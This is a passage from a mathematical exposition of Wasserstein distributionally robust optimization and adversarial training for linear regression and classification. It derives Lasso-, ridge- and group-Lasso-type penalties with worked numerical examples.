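Squaring does not change the minimizer. If we measure the moves in the maximum norm, then $\|\beta\|_*=\|\beta\|_1$ and the result is the square-root Lasso with $\lambda=\delta$, as Blanchet, Kang and Murthy found.

When expanded, both losses contain the mean squared error and $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. They differ only in the middle term, which is $2\delta\|\beta\|_*$ times the mean absolute residual for adversarial training and times the RMSE for order 2. For example, with absolute residuals of 1, 2 and 3, a dual norm of 2 and $\delta=0.5$, the ordinary loss is $14/3\approx4.67$. Adversarial training adds 1 to each absolute residual, so its loss is $(4+9+16)/3\approx9.67$. At order 2 the loss is $(2.16+1)^2\approx9.99$.

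The difference is small here because the residuals are similar in size. With 99 residuals of zero and one of 10, the mean absolute residual is 0.1 and the RMSE is 1, so the middle term is ten times as large at order 2. The order-2 adversary then uses its whole budget on the one badly fitted sample.

### All orders from 2 to infinity

Stefansson and colleagues prove that one formula covers the whole range $2\le p\le\infty$. They call it the robust quadratic form:

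$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-x^\top\beta)^2\big]=\sup_{t}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

where the budgets $t_i$ are non-negative and satisfy $\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\le\delta^p$, or $\max_i t_i\le\delta$ at $p=\infty$. The right-hand side is adversarial training with a separate radius for each sample, except that the adversary also chooses the radii.

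The proof for finite $p$ starts from the duality formula of the previous section, which replaces the shared budget with a price $\lambda$ and leaves a separate search around each sample. The price depends only on how far the sample moves. The adversary therefore picks the best direction for each distance $t$, and the search becomes one-dimensional:

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big\{(|r_i|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2-\lambda t^p\big\}.$$

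It remains to show that pricing the budget gives the same value as imposing it. Let $\nu=t^p$ be the amount that the adversary spends on a sample. The squared residual is then

$$r_i^2+2|r_i|\,\|\beta\|_*\,\nu^{1/p}+\|\beta\|_*^2\,\nu^{2/p}.$$

For $p\ge2$ neither exponent exceeds 1, so the function is concave in $\nu$, and standard convex duality completes the proof.

Concavity also explains why the adversary never needs to split a sample. Dividing the budget unevenly between two halves of the sample's mass gains no more than dividing it evenly. For general losses, Gao and Kleywegt had to allow one split sample. Stefansson and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that the right-hand side is a lower bound on the robust loss, but not when equality holds.

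In the example with residuals of 1, 2 and 3, a higher order makes the budgets more equal and the loss smaller:

| Order | Budgets $t_1,t_2,t_3$ | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| $p=2$ | 0.23, 0.46, 0.69 | 9.99 |
| $p=4$ | 0.42, 0.50, 0.55 | 9.75 |
| $p=\infty$ | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 9.67 |

There is no closed form for $p$ strictly between 2 and infinity, and the entry for $p=4$ comes from a numerical search. Stefansson and colleagues use a simple upper bound in their proofs, which has the same three terms as before but with $(\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|^q)^{1/q}$ in place of the mean absolute residual or the RMSE. The bound is exact at both ends of the range, and for $p=4$ it gives 9.78, compared with 9.75 from the search. The order $p$ thus mainly affects how strongly large residuals count in the penalty.

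### When adversarial training gives the Lasso or ridge solution

The expanded adversarial loss looks like the Lasso with a penalty weight proportional to the mean absolute residual. But that mean changes with $\beta$, so the two methods generally have different solutions. Ribeiro and colleagues found a condition under which the two solutions are the same.

Let $\hat\beta$ be the solution of adversarial training, suppose that none of its residuals is zero, and let $s_i=\pm1$ be the sign of residual $i$. Near $\hat\beta$ the mean absolute residual is

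$$\frac1n\sum_i s_i(y_i-x_i^\top\beta).$$

If the signed inputs $s_ix_i$ sum to zero, $\beta$ drops out, and the mean absolute residual is the constant $a=\frac1n\sum_i s_iy_i$. Completing the square then shows that $\hat\beta$ also minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\big(\delta\|\beta\|_*+a\big)^2.$$

The second term depends only on $\|\beta\|_*$ and grows with it. For disturbances measured in the maximum norm, comparing gradients shows that $\hat\beta$ solves the Lasso with weight $\lambda=2\delta(\delta\|\hat\beta\|_1+a)$. For the Euclidean norm, a nonzero $\hat\beta$ solves ridge regression with weight $\lambda=\delta^2+\delta a/\|\hat\beta\|_2$. Both weights depend on $\hat\beta$, so they can't be computed before fitting the model.

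The condition on signed inputs is hard to check in advance. A simpler set of conditions implies it:

- Every feature has mean zero.
- All outputs are positive.
- The coefficients are small enough that $\|\hat\beta\|_*\le\min_i y_i/\|x_i\|$.

No prediction can then exceed its output, so the residuals all have the same sign. Since the features sum to zero, the signed inputs do too. The constant $a$ is the mean output. These conditions describe a model without an intercept. Centring the outputs as well makes some of them negative, so the exact result no longer applies.

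For that case, Ribeiro and colleagues offer an approximation. If the features have a symmetric distribution with mean zero, changing the sign of an input does not change its distribution, and the average of the signed inputs tends to zero as $n$ grows. This argument treats the signs as independent of the inputs, which is reasonable when $\hat\beta$ is close to the true coefficients, because the residuals are then mostly noise. Under heavier shrinkage, the residuals still contain part of the signal, so their signs depend on the inputs. The resulting error in the gradient is the average signed input times $\delta\|\hat\beta\|_*$, so it also shrinks as the coefficients approach zero. The two methods should therefore differ most at moderate shrinkage.

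On the diabetes data, the difference is hard to see anywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues followed the ten coefficients as regularization changed, using a grid of 200 radii for adversarial training. Under the maximum norm, the coefficients were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's, and some were exactly zero. They later marked the part of the path where no prediction exceeds its output in absolute value, and the curves stayed extremely similar outside that part too.

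Adversarial training under the Euclidean norm resembled ridge regression except at large radii. The ridge coefficients decayed slowly towards zero as the penalty grew, whereas the adversarial ones all collapsed to zero near $\delta=10^{-0.5}\approx0.32$. In the formula for the ridge weight, $\delta a/\|\hat\beta\|_2$ goes to infinity as $\|\hat\beta\|_2$ approaches zero, so a finite radius can shrink every coefficient to zero, which ridge regression would do only with an infinite penalty.

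### Moving rows and moving columns

Adversarial training also fits into the older framework of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who obtained the square-root Lasso by minimizing the worst-case length of the residual vector when the columns of the data matrix $X$ are perturbed. For $\lambda=\delta$, each column can move a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt n\,\delta$. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training minimizes the same worst-case length when each row can move by at most $\delta$ instead.

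A bound on columns limits the total error in each feature, such as a laboratory measurement, but allows that error to fall mostly on a few patients. A bound on rows limits the error in each patient's record.

The worst column disturbance is the same as the worst disturbance at order 2. The residual vector lengthens most when every column moves parallel to it, with a sign that depends on the feature's coefficient. Each feature of sample $i$ then changes in magnitude by $\sqrt n\,\delta\,|r_i|/\|r\|_2=\delta|r_i|/\mathrm{RMSE}$, which is the sample's budget at order 2. In the example, each column can move by $\sqrt3\times0.5\approx0.87$, and the worst disturbance moves the three samples by 0.23, 0.46 and 0.69.

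The column bound permits some disturbances that the order-2 budget rules out. For example, it allows a full-size change to one feature in the first sample and to another feature in the second, which together exceed that budget. The larger set does not raise the worst-case loss, because such uncoordinated changes lengthen the residual vector less than coordinated ones do.

### Ridge regression as a robust problem

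None of these losses is ridge regression, whose penalty is $\|\beta\|_2^2$ with no middle term. In *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) obtain ridge regression, also called Tikhonov regularization, by weakening the adversary with a martingale constraint. The adversary can still spread out the mass that starts at a sample, but the average end point of that mass must be the sample itself.

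The proof expands the square. For a random move $\Delta$ with mean zero around sample $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\Delta^\top\beta)^2\big]=r_i^2-2r_i\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]^\top\beta+\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta^\top\beta)^2\big].$$

The middle term vanishes. With an order-2 budget and Euclidean distances, the last term averages at most $\delta^2\|\beta\|_2^2$ over the samples. The adversary attains this by sending half of each sample's mass a distance $\delta$ in the direction of $\beta$ and the other half equally far in the opposite direction. The robust loss is therefore

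$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2+\delta^2\|\beta\|_2^2,$$

which is ridge regression with $\lambda=\delta^2$. In the running example it is $4.67+1=5.67$, much less than the 9.67 of adversarial training. Ridge regression protects against noise in the inputs, while adversarial training protects against an opponent who knows the sign of every residual.

Li and colleagues also relax the constraint by letting each centre shift by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is ridge regression, and with no limit on $\varepsilon$ it is the ordinary order-2 problem. Adversarial training lies on the way. For $\varepsilon\le\delta$ the adversary shifts every centre by the full $\varepsilon$ and spends the rest of its budget on scatter. Expanding the square as before gives

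$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|+\delta^2\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

At $\varepsilon=\delta$, this is the adversarial loss under the Euclidean norm. In the example, the loss is 5.67 at $\varepsilon=0$, 7.67 at $\varepsilon=0.25$ and 9.67 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. It reaches 9.99 once $\varepsilon$ allows the largest order-2 budget of 0.69, and stays there for larger $\varepsilon$.

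### Very small and very large radii

Suppose there are more features than samples and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the data perfectly, and the one with the smallest $\|\beta\|_*$ is called the minimum-norm interpolator. As the penalty weight shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, and the Lasso has solutions that approach one with the smallest $\|\beta\|_1$. Both leave nonzero residuals at any positive weight, whereas adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator at every positive radius up to a threshold.

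The reason is that, in ridge regression and the Lasso, a small enough residual always lowers the penalty by more than it raises the squared error. Let $N$ be the smallest dual norm that fits the outputs, and let $\alpha_i$ be the rate at which $N$ changes with output $i$. Leaving a small residual $r_i$ of the right sign lowers the norm by about $|\alpha_i||r_i|$. The penalty therefore falls in proportion to $|r_i|$, while the squared error rises by only $r_i^2/n$.

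In adversarial training the sample already has a disturbed residual of $\delta N$, so an additional $|r_i|$ raises the loss by about $2\delta N|r_i|/n$. The smaller norm lowers it by about $2\delta^2N|\alpha_i||r_i|$. Cost and gain are now both proportional to $|r_i|$, and the residual does not pay as long as $\delta|\alpha_i|\le1/n$. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this simple comparison gives the exact threshold. The vector $\alpha$ solves the problem

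$$\max_\alpha\;\alpha^\top y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1,$$

and the minimum-norm interpolator solves adversarial training if and only if $\delta\le1/(n\max_i|\alpha_i|)$.

Stefansson and colleagues extend the result to the other orders. Every order above 2 has the same threshold as adversarial training, because the adversary's best response to a perfect fit is to give all samples the same budget. At order 2 the threshold is $1/(\sqrt n\,\|\alpha\|_2)$, which is at least as high as the threshold for adversarial training and usually higher. If several vectors $\alpha$ solve the problem above, the one with the smallest norm determines the threshold, using the maximum norm for orders above 2 and the Euclidean norm for order 2. Solving two convex programs is enough to compute the threshold.

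At the other extreme, all coefficients are zero. Near $\beta=0$ the residuals are roughly the outputs, and a small $\beta$ lowers the mean squared error by at most about $\frac2n\|X^\top y\|\,\|\beta\|_*$. The adversary meanwhile adds about $2\delta\|\beta\|_*$ times an average of the absolute outputs. For adversarial training this is the ordinary mean, so zero is optimal if and only if

$$\delta\ge\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}.$$

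For general $p$, Stefansson and colleagues find that all the coefficients become zero once the radius reaches $\|X^\top y\|/(n^{1/p}\|y\|_q)$. This threshold rises with $p$, so the square-root Lasso sets every coefficient to zero at a smaller radius than adversarial training does. The ordinary Lasso also has such a threshold, but the ridge regression coefficients reach zero only as the penalty goes to infinity, unless $X^\top y$ is zero.

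A data set with two samples shows both extremes. Let the inputs be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, let the outputs be 1 and 2, and measure moves by the Euclidean norm. The minimum-norm interpolator is $(1,2,0)$, whose norm is $\sqrt5$, and $\alpha=(1,2)/\sqrt5\approx(0.447,0.894)$. The thresholds are:

| Method | Interpolates up to | All coefficients zero from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $1/(2\times0.894)=0.559$ | $\sqrt5/3=0.745$ |
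| Order 2 | $1/\sqrt2=0.707$ | $1/\sqrt2=0.707$ |

At order 2, the solution jumps from $(1,2,0)$, a perfect fit, to zero at $\delta=0.707$. At that radius, every point on the line between the two is a solution. Under adversarial training, the change happens over a range of radii. At $\delta=0.65$, for example, the coefficients are about $(1,1.67,0)$, which still fit the first output exactly but underestimate the second. Ridge regression gives $(1,2,0)/(1+2\lambda)$, which shrinks smoothly with no thresholds.

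Ribeiro and colleagues use a single sample to explain why the solution changes abruptly with the radius $\delta$. If the input has length 1, the output is 1 and the coefficients are $c$ times the input, then the square root of the adversarial loss is $|1-c|+\delta|c|$. This function is piecewise linear, with kinks at 0 and 1. Its minimum is at 1 for $\delta<1$ and at 0 for $\delta>1$, and no radius makes a point strictly between them the only minimizer. In their simulations with 60 samples and 200 features, the training error of adversarial training dropped suddenly at the computed threshold, while the errors of ridge regression and the Lasso declined gradually.

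The minimum-norm interpolator, though defined without an adversary, therefore solves adversarial training at every radius below the threshold, so training with a smaller radius changes nothing. On new data, an attack of size $\delta_{\text{test}}$ raises the root of the expected squared error by at most $\delta_{\text{test}}\|\hat\beta\|_*$. This bound is useful only if the interpolator minimizes the dual of the norm that measures the attack. If it minimizes the Euclidean norm but the attacker can change every feature by $\delta_{\text{test}}$, the bound can be larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$.

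Interpolation can be a poor choice for prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes. With 1,000 genetic features, the Lasso and adversarial training at their best settings predicted much better than the interpolator with the smallest $\|\beta\|_1$. The advantage largely disappeared as the number of features grew.

### Computing the solution

For $2\le p\le\infty$, the robust loss is a maximum of convex functions of $\beta$, so it is convex. General-purpose convex solvers can minimize it, but they become very slow with many features. The gradient methods used to train neural networks can handle large problems, but they converge slowly because the loss has kinks wherever a residual or a coefficient is zero. Two approaches designed for this problem use the squares in the robust quadratic form.

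The first writes each square as a maximum, $u^2=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\{\alpha u-\alpha^2/4\}$. The budgets $t_i$ then enter linearly, and the adversary's best choice of them has a closed form. Stefansson and colleagues arrive at

$$\min_\beta\,\sup_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{n^{1/p}\delta\|\beta\|_*\|\alpha\|_q+\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\alpha_i|r_i|-\frac{\alpha_i^2}{4}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a vector of auxiliary variables. The expression is convex in $\beta$, and after the substitution $\gamma_i=\alpha_i^q$ it is concave in $\gamma$. It is therefore a saddle-point problem that existing software for this class can solve.

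The second approach writes the square of a sum as a minimum. For non-negative numbers $u_0,\dots,u_d$,

$$(u_0+\dots+u_d)^2=\inf_{\eta}\sum_{j=0}^d\frac{u_j^2}{\eta_j},$$

where the $\eta_j$ are positive and sum to 1. The best $\eta_j$ are proportional to the $u_j$. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, apply this identity to $|r_i|+\delta|\beta_1|+\dots+\delta|\beta_d|$, the disturbed residual under the maximum norm. For fixed $\eta$, the loss is a sum of weighted squares, and minimizing it is a weighted ridge regression:

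$$\min_\beta\;\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\sum_{j=1}^d\gamma_j\beta_j^2.$$

The algorithm alternates between solving this problem and recomputing the weights from the latest residuals $r_i$ and coefficients $\hat\beta_j$:

$$w_i=\frac{|r_i|+\delta\|\hat\beta\|_1}{|r_i|},\qquad \gamma_j=\frac{\delta}{|\hat\beta_j|}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\delta\|\hat\beta\|_1\big).$$

Suppose that the residuals are again 1, 2 and 3, that $\delta=0.5$ and that $\hat\beta=(1.5,-0.5)$. The disturbed residuals are 2, 3 and 4, so the samples get the weights 2, 1.5 and 1.33, and the coefficients get the penalties 3 and 9. The smaller coefficient has the larger penalty, which pushes it further towards zero in the next round. Samples that already fit well get a larger weight, which keeps their residuals small.

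Both weights involve a division by zero when the model fits a sample perfectly or drops a feature, which are the cases that make the method interesting. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore add a tiny constant, $10^{-20}$ in their experiments, to the squares of the residuals and coefficients before computing the weights. A positive constant also lets them guarantee convergence. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same solver for the regression problems inside another method and describes this safeguard as critical.

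Each round takes as much computation as one ridge regression. The matrix to invert can have either $d$ or $n$ rows, so the time for an exact solution grows with the larger of the two numbers times the square of the smaller. When both are large, Ribeiro and colleagues solve the ridge problem only approximately, by the conjugate gradient method, since the weights are about to change anyway.

The method needs this gain in speed to be practical in genetics. On whole-genome data from 504 wheat lines, the tailored solver converged in under 5 minutes, while the general-purpose solver CVXPY had not converged after a day. Adversarial training with a default radius explained 35% of the variance in test data. The Lasso explained 38% with a penalty weight chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on parts of the data. The interquartile ranges overlapped almost completely.

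Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked the test inputs of seven smaller data sets, with a radius of 0.2. Adversarial training did better than the Lasso on all seven. On the diabetes data it still explained 20% of the variance, compared with 4% for the Lasso.

Stefansson and colleagues extend the reweighting scheme to all orders from 2 to infinity, still for the maximum norm. Before each weight update, their version computes the adversary's best budgets $t_i$, which then replace $\delta$ in the formulas. On simulated data with ten features, the robust losses from this method and the saddle-point solver differed by only $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$. Reweighting was several orders of magnitude faster at $p=2$ and $p=\infty$ but only slightly faster at $p=3$ and $p=6$, where finding the budgets requires a numerical search in every round.

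## The penalties that result in logistic regression, support vector machines and other linear predictors

A classifier's loss depends on the margin $m_i=y_i\,x_i^\top\beta$, which is positive when the model classifies sample $i$ correctly. Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the support vector machine uses the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$. Both grow only linearly as the margin falls, so the robust loss in DRO of order 1 is finite. It equals the average loss plus $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, whereas adversarial training subtracts the same term from each sample's margin before computing the loss.

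### A penalty outside the loss

Suppose the labels are fixed. For $L$ equal to the logistic or the hinge loss, Blanchet and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(y\,x^\top\beta)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(m_i)+\delta\|\beta\|_*.$$

The logistic and hinge losses never change faster than the margin. Moving an input by a distance $t$ lowers its margin by at most $t\|\beta\|_*$, so it raises the loss by at most the same amount. The average distance moved is at most $\delta$, so the robust loss exceeds the original expected loss by at most $\delta\|\beta\|_*$.

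The adversary can come close to this bound by moving a small probability mass $\varepsilon$ from a sample with margin $m$ a distance $\delta/\varepsilon$ in the worst direction. The margin of this mass falls to $m-\delta\|\beta\|_*/\varepsilon$. Both losses are at least the negative of the margin, so the mass's contribution to the expected loss rises from $\varepsilon L(m)$ to at least $\delta\|\beta\|_*-\varepsilon m$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the increase approaches $\delta\|\beta\|_*$.

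Blanchet and colleagues reach the same result through strong duality. The dual problem subtracts $\lambda$ times the distance the adversary moves each input from the resulting loss, then adds $\lambda\delta$ and minimizes over $\lambda$. If $\lambda<\|\beta\|_*$, the adversary can increase the objective without limit by moving inputs farther. If $\lambda\ge\|\beta\|_*$, no move increases it, so the objective is the original loss plus $\lambda\delta$. The minimum is at $\lambda=\|\beta\|_*$, which gives the penalty $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. With the maximum norm on the inputs, this is logistic regression with the penalty $\delta\|\beta\|_1$.

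Take two samples with margins 2 and $-1$, and let $\delta\|\beta\|_*=0.5$. The average hinge loss is 1 and the robust loss is 1.5. The adversary attains the robust loss by using the whole budget to lower the misclassified sample's margin from $-1$ to $-2$. For the logistic loss, the average is 0.720 and the robust loss is 1.220, but the same move gives only 1.127 because the slope of the logistic loss is still below 1 in magnitude there. Moving a tenth of that sample's mass ten times as far gives 1.204, and moving a hundredth of it a hundred times as far gives 1.219, but no distribution attains 1.220.

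Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show when an adversary who can only move whole samples does as well as one who can split them. It is enough that, for every $\beta$, at least one sample lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this condition means that no $\beta$ gives every sample a margin of 1 or more, so no linear classifier separates the classes. The logistic loss never satisfies the condition. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's earlier robust derivation of the support vector machine required non-separable data, and the Wasserstein version removes that restriction by letting the adversary split a sample.

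The textbook support vector machine penalizes $\|\beta\|_2^2$ instead of $\|\beta\|_2$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that their robust problem does not produce the squared penalty. Still, for every radius, some weight on $\|\beta\|_2^2$ gives the same solution.

If the adversary can also flip labels, each flip uses $\kappa$ of its budget, measured in the same units as distance. In logistic regression, flipping the label of a sample with margin $m$ raises its loss by exactly $m$, while using the same budget to move the sample raises the loss by at most $\kappa\|\beta\|_*$. Flipping is therefore the better use of the budget when the sample's distance from the decision boundary, $m/\|\beta\|_*$, exceeds $\kappa$, so the samples that the model classifies most confidently are the most exposed to label errors. In the example, with $\|\beta\|_*=1$, $\delta=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, the adversary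 flips the label of the sample with margin 2, which uses the entire budget and raises the robust loss to 1.720. If $\kappa$ is at least 2, flipping gains nothing over movement and the robust loss stays at 1.220.

### A penalty inside the loss

In adversarial training, the attack can shift each prediction $x_i^\top\beta$ by up to $\delta\|\beta\|_*$ in either direction. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. Ribeiro and colleagues use this fact to solve the inner maximization for every convex loss that is lower semicontinuous, a mild continuity condition. If the loss decreases with the margin, the harmful end is the lower one, and the objective becomes

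$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL\big(m_i-\delta\|\beta\|_*\big).$$

The margins of 2 and $-1$ fall to 1.5 and $-1.5$:

| Loss | No adversary | Adversarial training | DRO at order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.720 | 0.951 | 1.220 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Adversarial training adds less to the loss because one of the two samples is correctly classified with a margin of 2. Under the hinge loss, that sample still has zero loss after the attack, and only the misclassified sample's loss rises, by the full 0.5. Under the logistic loss, the increase is 0.074 for the sample with margin 2 and 0.388 for the misclassified sample. For a sample with margin 5, it would be only 0.004.

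With a Wasserstein distance of order 1, the adversary can divide its budget unevenly among the samples and use it where the loss is steepest. The penalty then depends only on the coefficients, not on how well the model fits the data. In adversarial training, by contrast, the effective penalty shrinks as the fit improves.

### What happens when the classes are separable

Suppose some $\beta$ puts every sample on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance greater than $\delta$. All the disturbed margins $m_i-\delta\|\beta\|_*$ are then positive, and doubling $\beta$ doubles them. The adversarial logistic loss therefore falls towards zero as $\beta$ is scaled up and has no minimizer, just like unpenalized logistic regression on separable data. The adversarial hinge loss reaches zero at finite coefficients, but infinitely many coefficient vectors minimize it. A penalty outside the loss prevents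 both problems because it keeps growing with $\beta$.

A data set with one feature shows how much the two fits can differ. Let the two samples be $x = 2$ with label $+1$ and $x = -1$ with label $-1$, and use the logistic loss without an intercept. The decision boundary is at 0, and the closer sample is 1 away from it.

| Radius $\delta$ | Coefficient, DRO at order 1 | Coefficient, adversarial training |
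|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.15 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training has a solution only when the radius exceeds 1, because the attack can then push the closer sample across the boundary. The coefficient shrinks to zero at a radius of 1.5, twice the 0.75 needed when the penalty is outside the loss. Near $\beta=0$ the logistic loss has slope $1/2$ at every sample, so a term inside the loss has half the effect of the same term outside.

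When there are more features than samples and the inputs are linearly independent, we can choose $\beta$ to give every sample any margin we like, so the data are always separable. In linear regression, adversarial training with a small radius then returns the minimum-norm interpolator. In logistic regression, it has no minimizer, so a small attack radius can't replace a penalty.

### Absolute error, quantiles and the Huber loss

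The same arguments apply to regression when the loss grows at most linearly with the residual $r_i$. If the outputs are fixed and the largest slope of the loss is $s$, the penalty at order 1 is $s\delta\|\beta\|_*$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues work out the slopes of several standard losses:

- The $\epsilon$-insensitive loss of support vector regression ignores errors up to a tolerance $\epsilon$ and grows with slope 1 beyond it. With a tolerance of zero, it is the absolute error.
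- The quantile loss gives positive residuals the weight $\tau$ and negative ones the weight $1-\tau$, so that the model predicts the $\tau$-quantile of the output instead of its mean. Its largest slope is the larger of the two weights.
- The Huber loss is $r^2/2$ for residuals up to a threshold $k$ and continues with slope $k$ beyond it, which limits the influence of outliers.

For residuals of 2 and $-0.5$ with $\delta\|\beta\|_*=0.5$, the losses are:

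| Loss | Largest slope | No adversary | Adversarial training | DRO at order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 1.250 | 1.750 | 1.750 |
| $\epsilon$-insensitive, $\epsilon=1$ | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Quantile, $\tau=0.9$ | 0.9 | 0.925 | 1.175 | 1.375 |
| Huber, $k=1$ | 1 | 0.813 | 1.250 | 1.313 |
| Squared error | none | 2.125 | 3.625 | infinite |

For the absolute error, adversarial training and order 1 give the same value. The attack changes $|r_i|$ to $|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*$, and the added term is the same for every observation, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Since the ambiguity sets shrink as the order grows, every order in between must also give this value. Under the maximum norm, adversarial training with the absolute error is therefore exactly least absolute deviations with a Lasso penalty.

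The quantile loss differs because it is much steeper on one side. At order 1, the adversary uses the whole budget to enlarge the positive residual, where each unit adds 0.9 to the loss. In adversarial training, the negative residual receives its own share of the attack, and each unit there adds only 0.1.

The reduction fails for the squared error. As $k$ grows, the Huber loss approaches $r^2/2$ and its penalty $k\delta\|\beta\|_*$ grows without limit.

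If the adversary can also move outputs, and each unit of movement uses $\kappa$ of its budget $\delta$, the penalty becomes $s\delta\max(\|\beta\|_*,1/\kappa)$. When $\|\beta\|_*$ is below $1/\kappa$, moving outputs does more harm than moving inputs, so the penalty stays at $s\delta/\kappa$ whatever the coefficients are.

### Which losses allow an exact penalty

The largest slope of the loss always gives an upper bound on the robust loss. For equality at order 1, the adversary must be able to find that slope and keep it over long distances. *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2026) shows that equality holds if, from some starting point and in suitable directions, the average slope over ever longer moves comes arbitrarily close to the largest slope. Every convex loss with a bounded slope meets this condition, because the slope of a convex function never decreases along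 a line. For convex losses, the reduction therefore holds for all distributions and radii if and only if the slope is bounded.

If a loss isn't convex, adding the penalty to the average loss can overstate the robust loss, even when the slope is bounded. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^m)$, a smooth version of counting errors, has a largest slope of $1/4$ and never exceeds 1. For margins of 2 and $-1$, its average is 0.425. With a radius of 0.5, adding the penalty of $0.25\times0.5$ gives 0.550, but the true robust loss is 0.527. The gap grows without limit as the radius increases, because the penalty keeps growing while the robust loss stays at or below 1.

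The long moves also require unrestricted inputs. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, for example, the penalty gives only an upper bound on the robust loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that a finite convex program still gives the exact robust loss when the permitted region is convex and closed and the loss is piecewise linear, like the hinge and quantile losses.

When the order is above 1, few losses reduce to an added penalty. From every point, and for every length $t$, some move of length $t$ must raise the loss by the full $st$. Huang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for expected losses, again over all distributions and radii. A convex loss satisfies it only if it is a maximum of linear functions, each plus a constant, whose coefficient vectors all have the same dual norm. The absolute error satisfies it, with coefficient vectors $\beta$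 and $-\beta$. The hinge loss fails because it has a flat piece, and the logistic loss fails because it never reaches its largest slope.

For the hinge loss, let a single sample have margin 3, with $\|\beta\|_*=1$ and $\delta=0.5$. The ordinary loss is zero, and the robust loss is 0.5 at order 1, 0.031 at order 2 and zero at order infinity. At order 2, the adversary does best by moving 1/64 of the mass a distance of 4. Neither a penalty outside the loss nor one inside it gives 0.031.

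The hinge loss regains an exact penalty at order 2 if one squares it and then takes the root of the average:

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,1-m_i)^2}+\delta\|\beta\|_*.$$

In the example with margins 2 and $-1$, this is $1.414+0.5=1.914$. The square-root Lasso has the same structure, with $|r_i|$ in place of the hinge loss. Huang and colleagues extend the pattern to every finite order $p$ above 1, replacing squares and square roots with $p$-th powers and $p$-th roots, and identify all the convex losses for which it holds.

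For general transport costs, which need not be powers of a distance, Shafiee and colleagues show that under regularity conditions the robust loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on its first and higher derivatives. For squared-error regression at order 2, the robust loss equals a sum of this form, with the term $2\delta\|\beta\|_*\mathrm{RMSE}$ coming from the first derivative and $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ from the second.

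The linearity of the predictor also matters. Huang and colleagues consider a classifier that predicts the sign of a function $f(x)$, and ask when the worst case over all inputs reduces to a worst case over the single number $y f(x)$. If moves are measured in the Euclidean norm, this reduction holds for quantiles of $y f(x)$, over all distributions and radii, only if $f$ is linear up to a constant.

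### Groups of features and the graphical Lasso

A suitable norm on the inputs can make the penalty remove whole groups of features. For example, a survey answer with five categories enters a linear model as several indicator features, and dropping only some of them makes little sense.

Divide the features into groups, and write $\Delta_g$ and $\beta_g$ for the entries of the disturbance and the coefficients in group $g$. Let the cost of a move be the largest Euclidean length of any $\Delta_g$. Each group can then move by up to $\delta$ independently of the others, and the dual norm adds up the groups:

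$$\|\Delta\|=\max_g\|\Delta_g\|_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\|\beta\|_*=\sum_g\|\beta_g\|_2.$$

This sum of group lengths, $\sum_g \|\beta_g\|_2$, is the group Lasso penalty. For $\beta=(3,-4,2)$, with the first two features in one group and the third in its own, it is $5+2=7$. The length $\|\beta_g\|_2$ has a kink only where all the coefficients in the group are zero, so they tend to become zero together. With this transport cost, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 gives logistic regression with a group penalty, and the distance of order 2 gives a square-root group Lasso.

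Many versions of the group lasso multiply the penalty of a group with $d_g$ features by $\sqrt{d_g}$. The corresponding transport cost is $\max_g\|\Delta_g\|_2/\sqrt{d_g}$, so a group can move by up to $\sqrt{d_g}\,\delta$, the distance it moves when each of its features changes by $\delta$.

The graphical Lasso is not a prediction method but estimates the inverse $K$ of a covariance matrix. For normally distributed data, a zero entry $K_{jk}$ means that variables $j$ and $k$ are independent given all the others. If $S$ is the sample covariance matrix of centred data, the method minimizes

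$$-\log\det K+\operatorname{tr}(SK)+\delta\sum_{j,k}|K_{jk}|.$$

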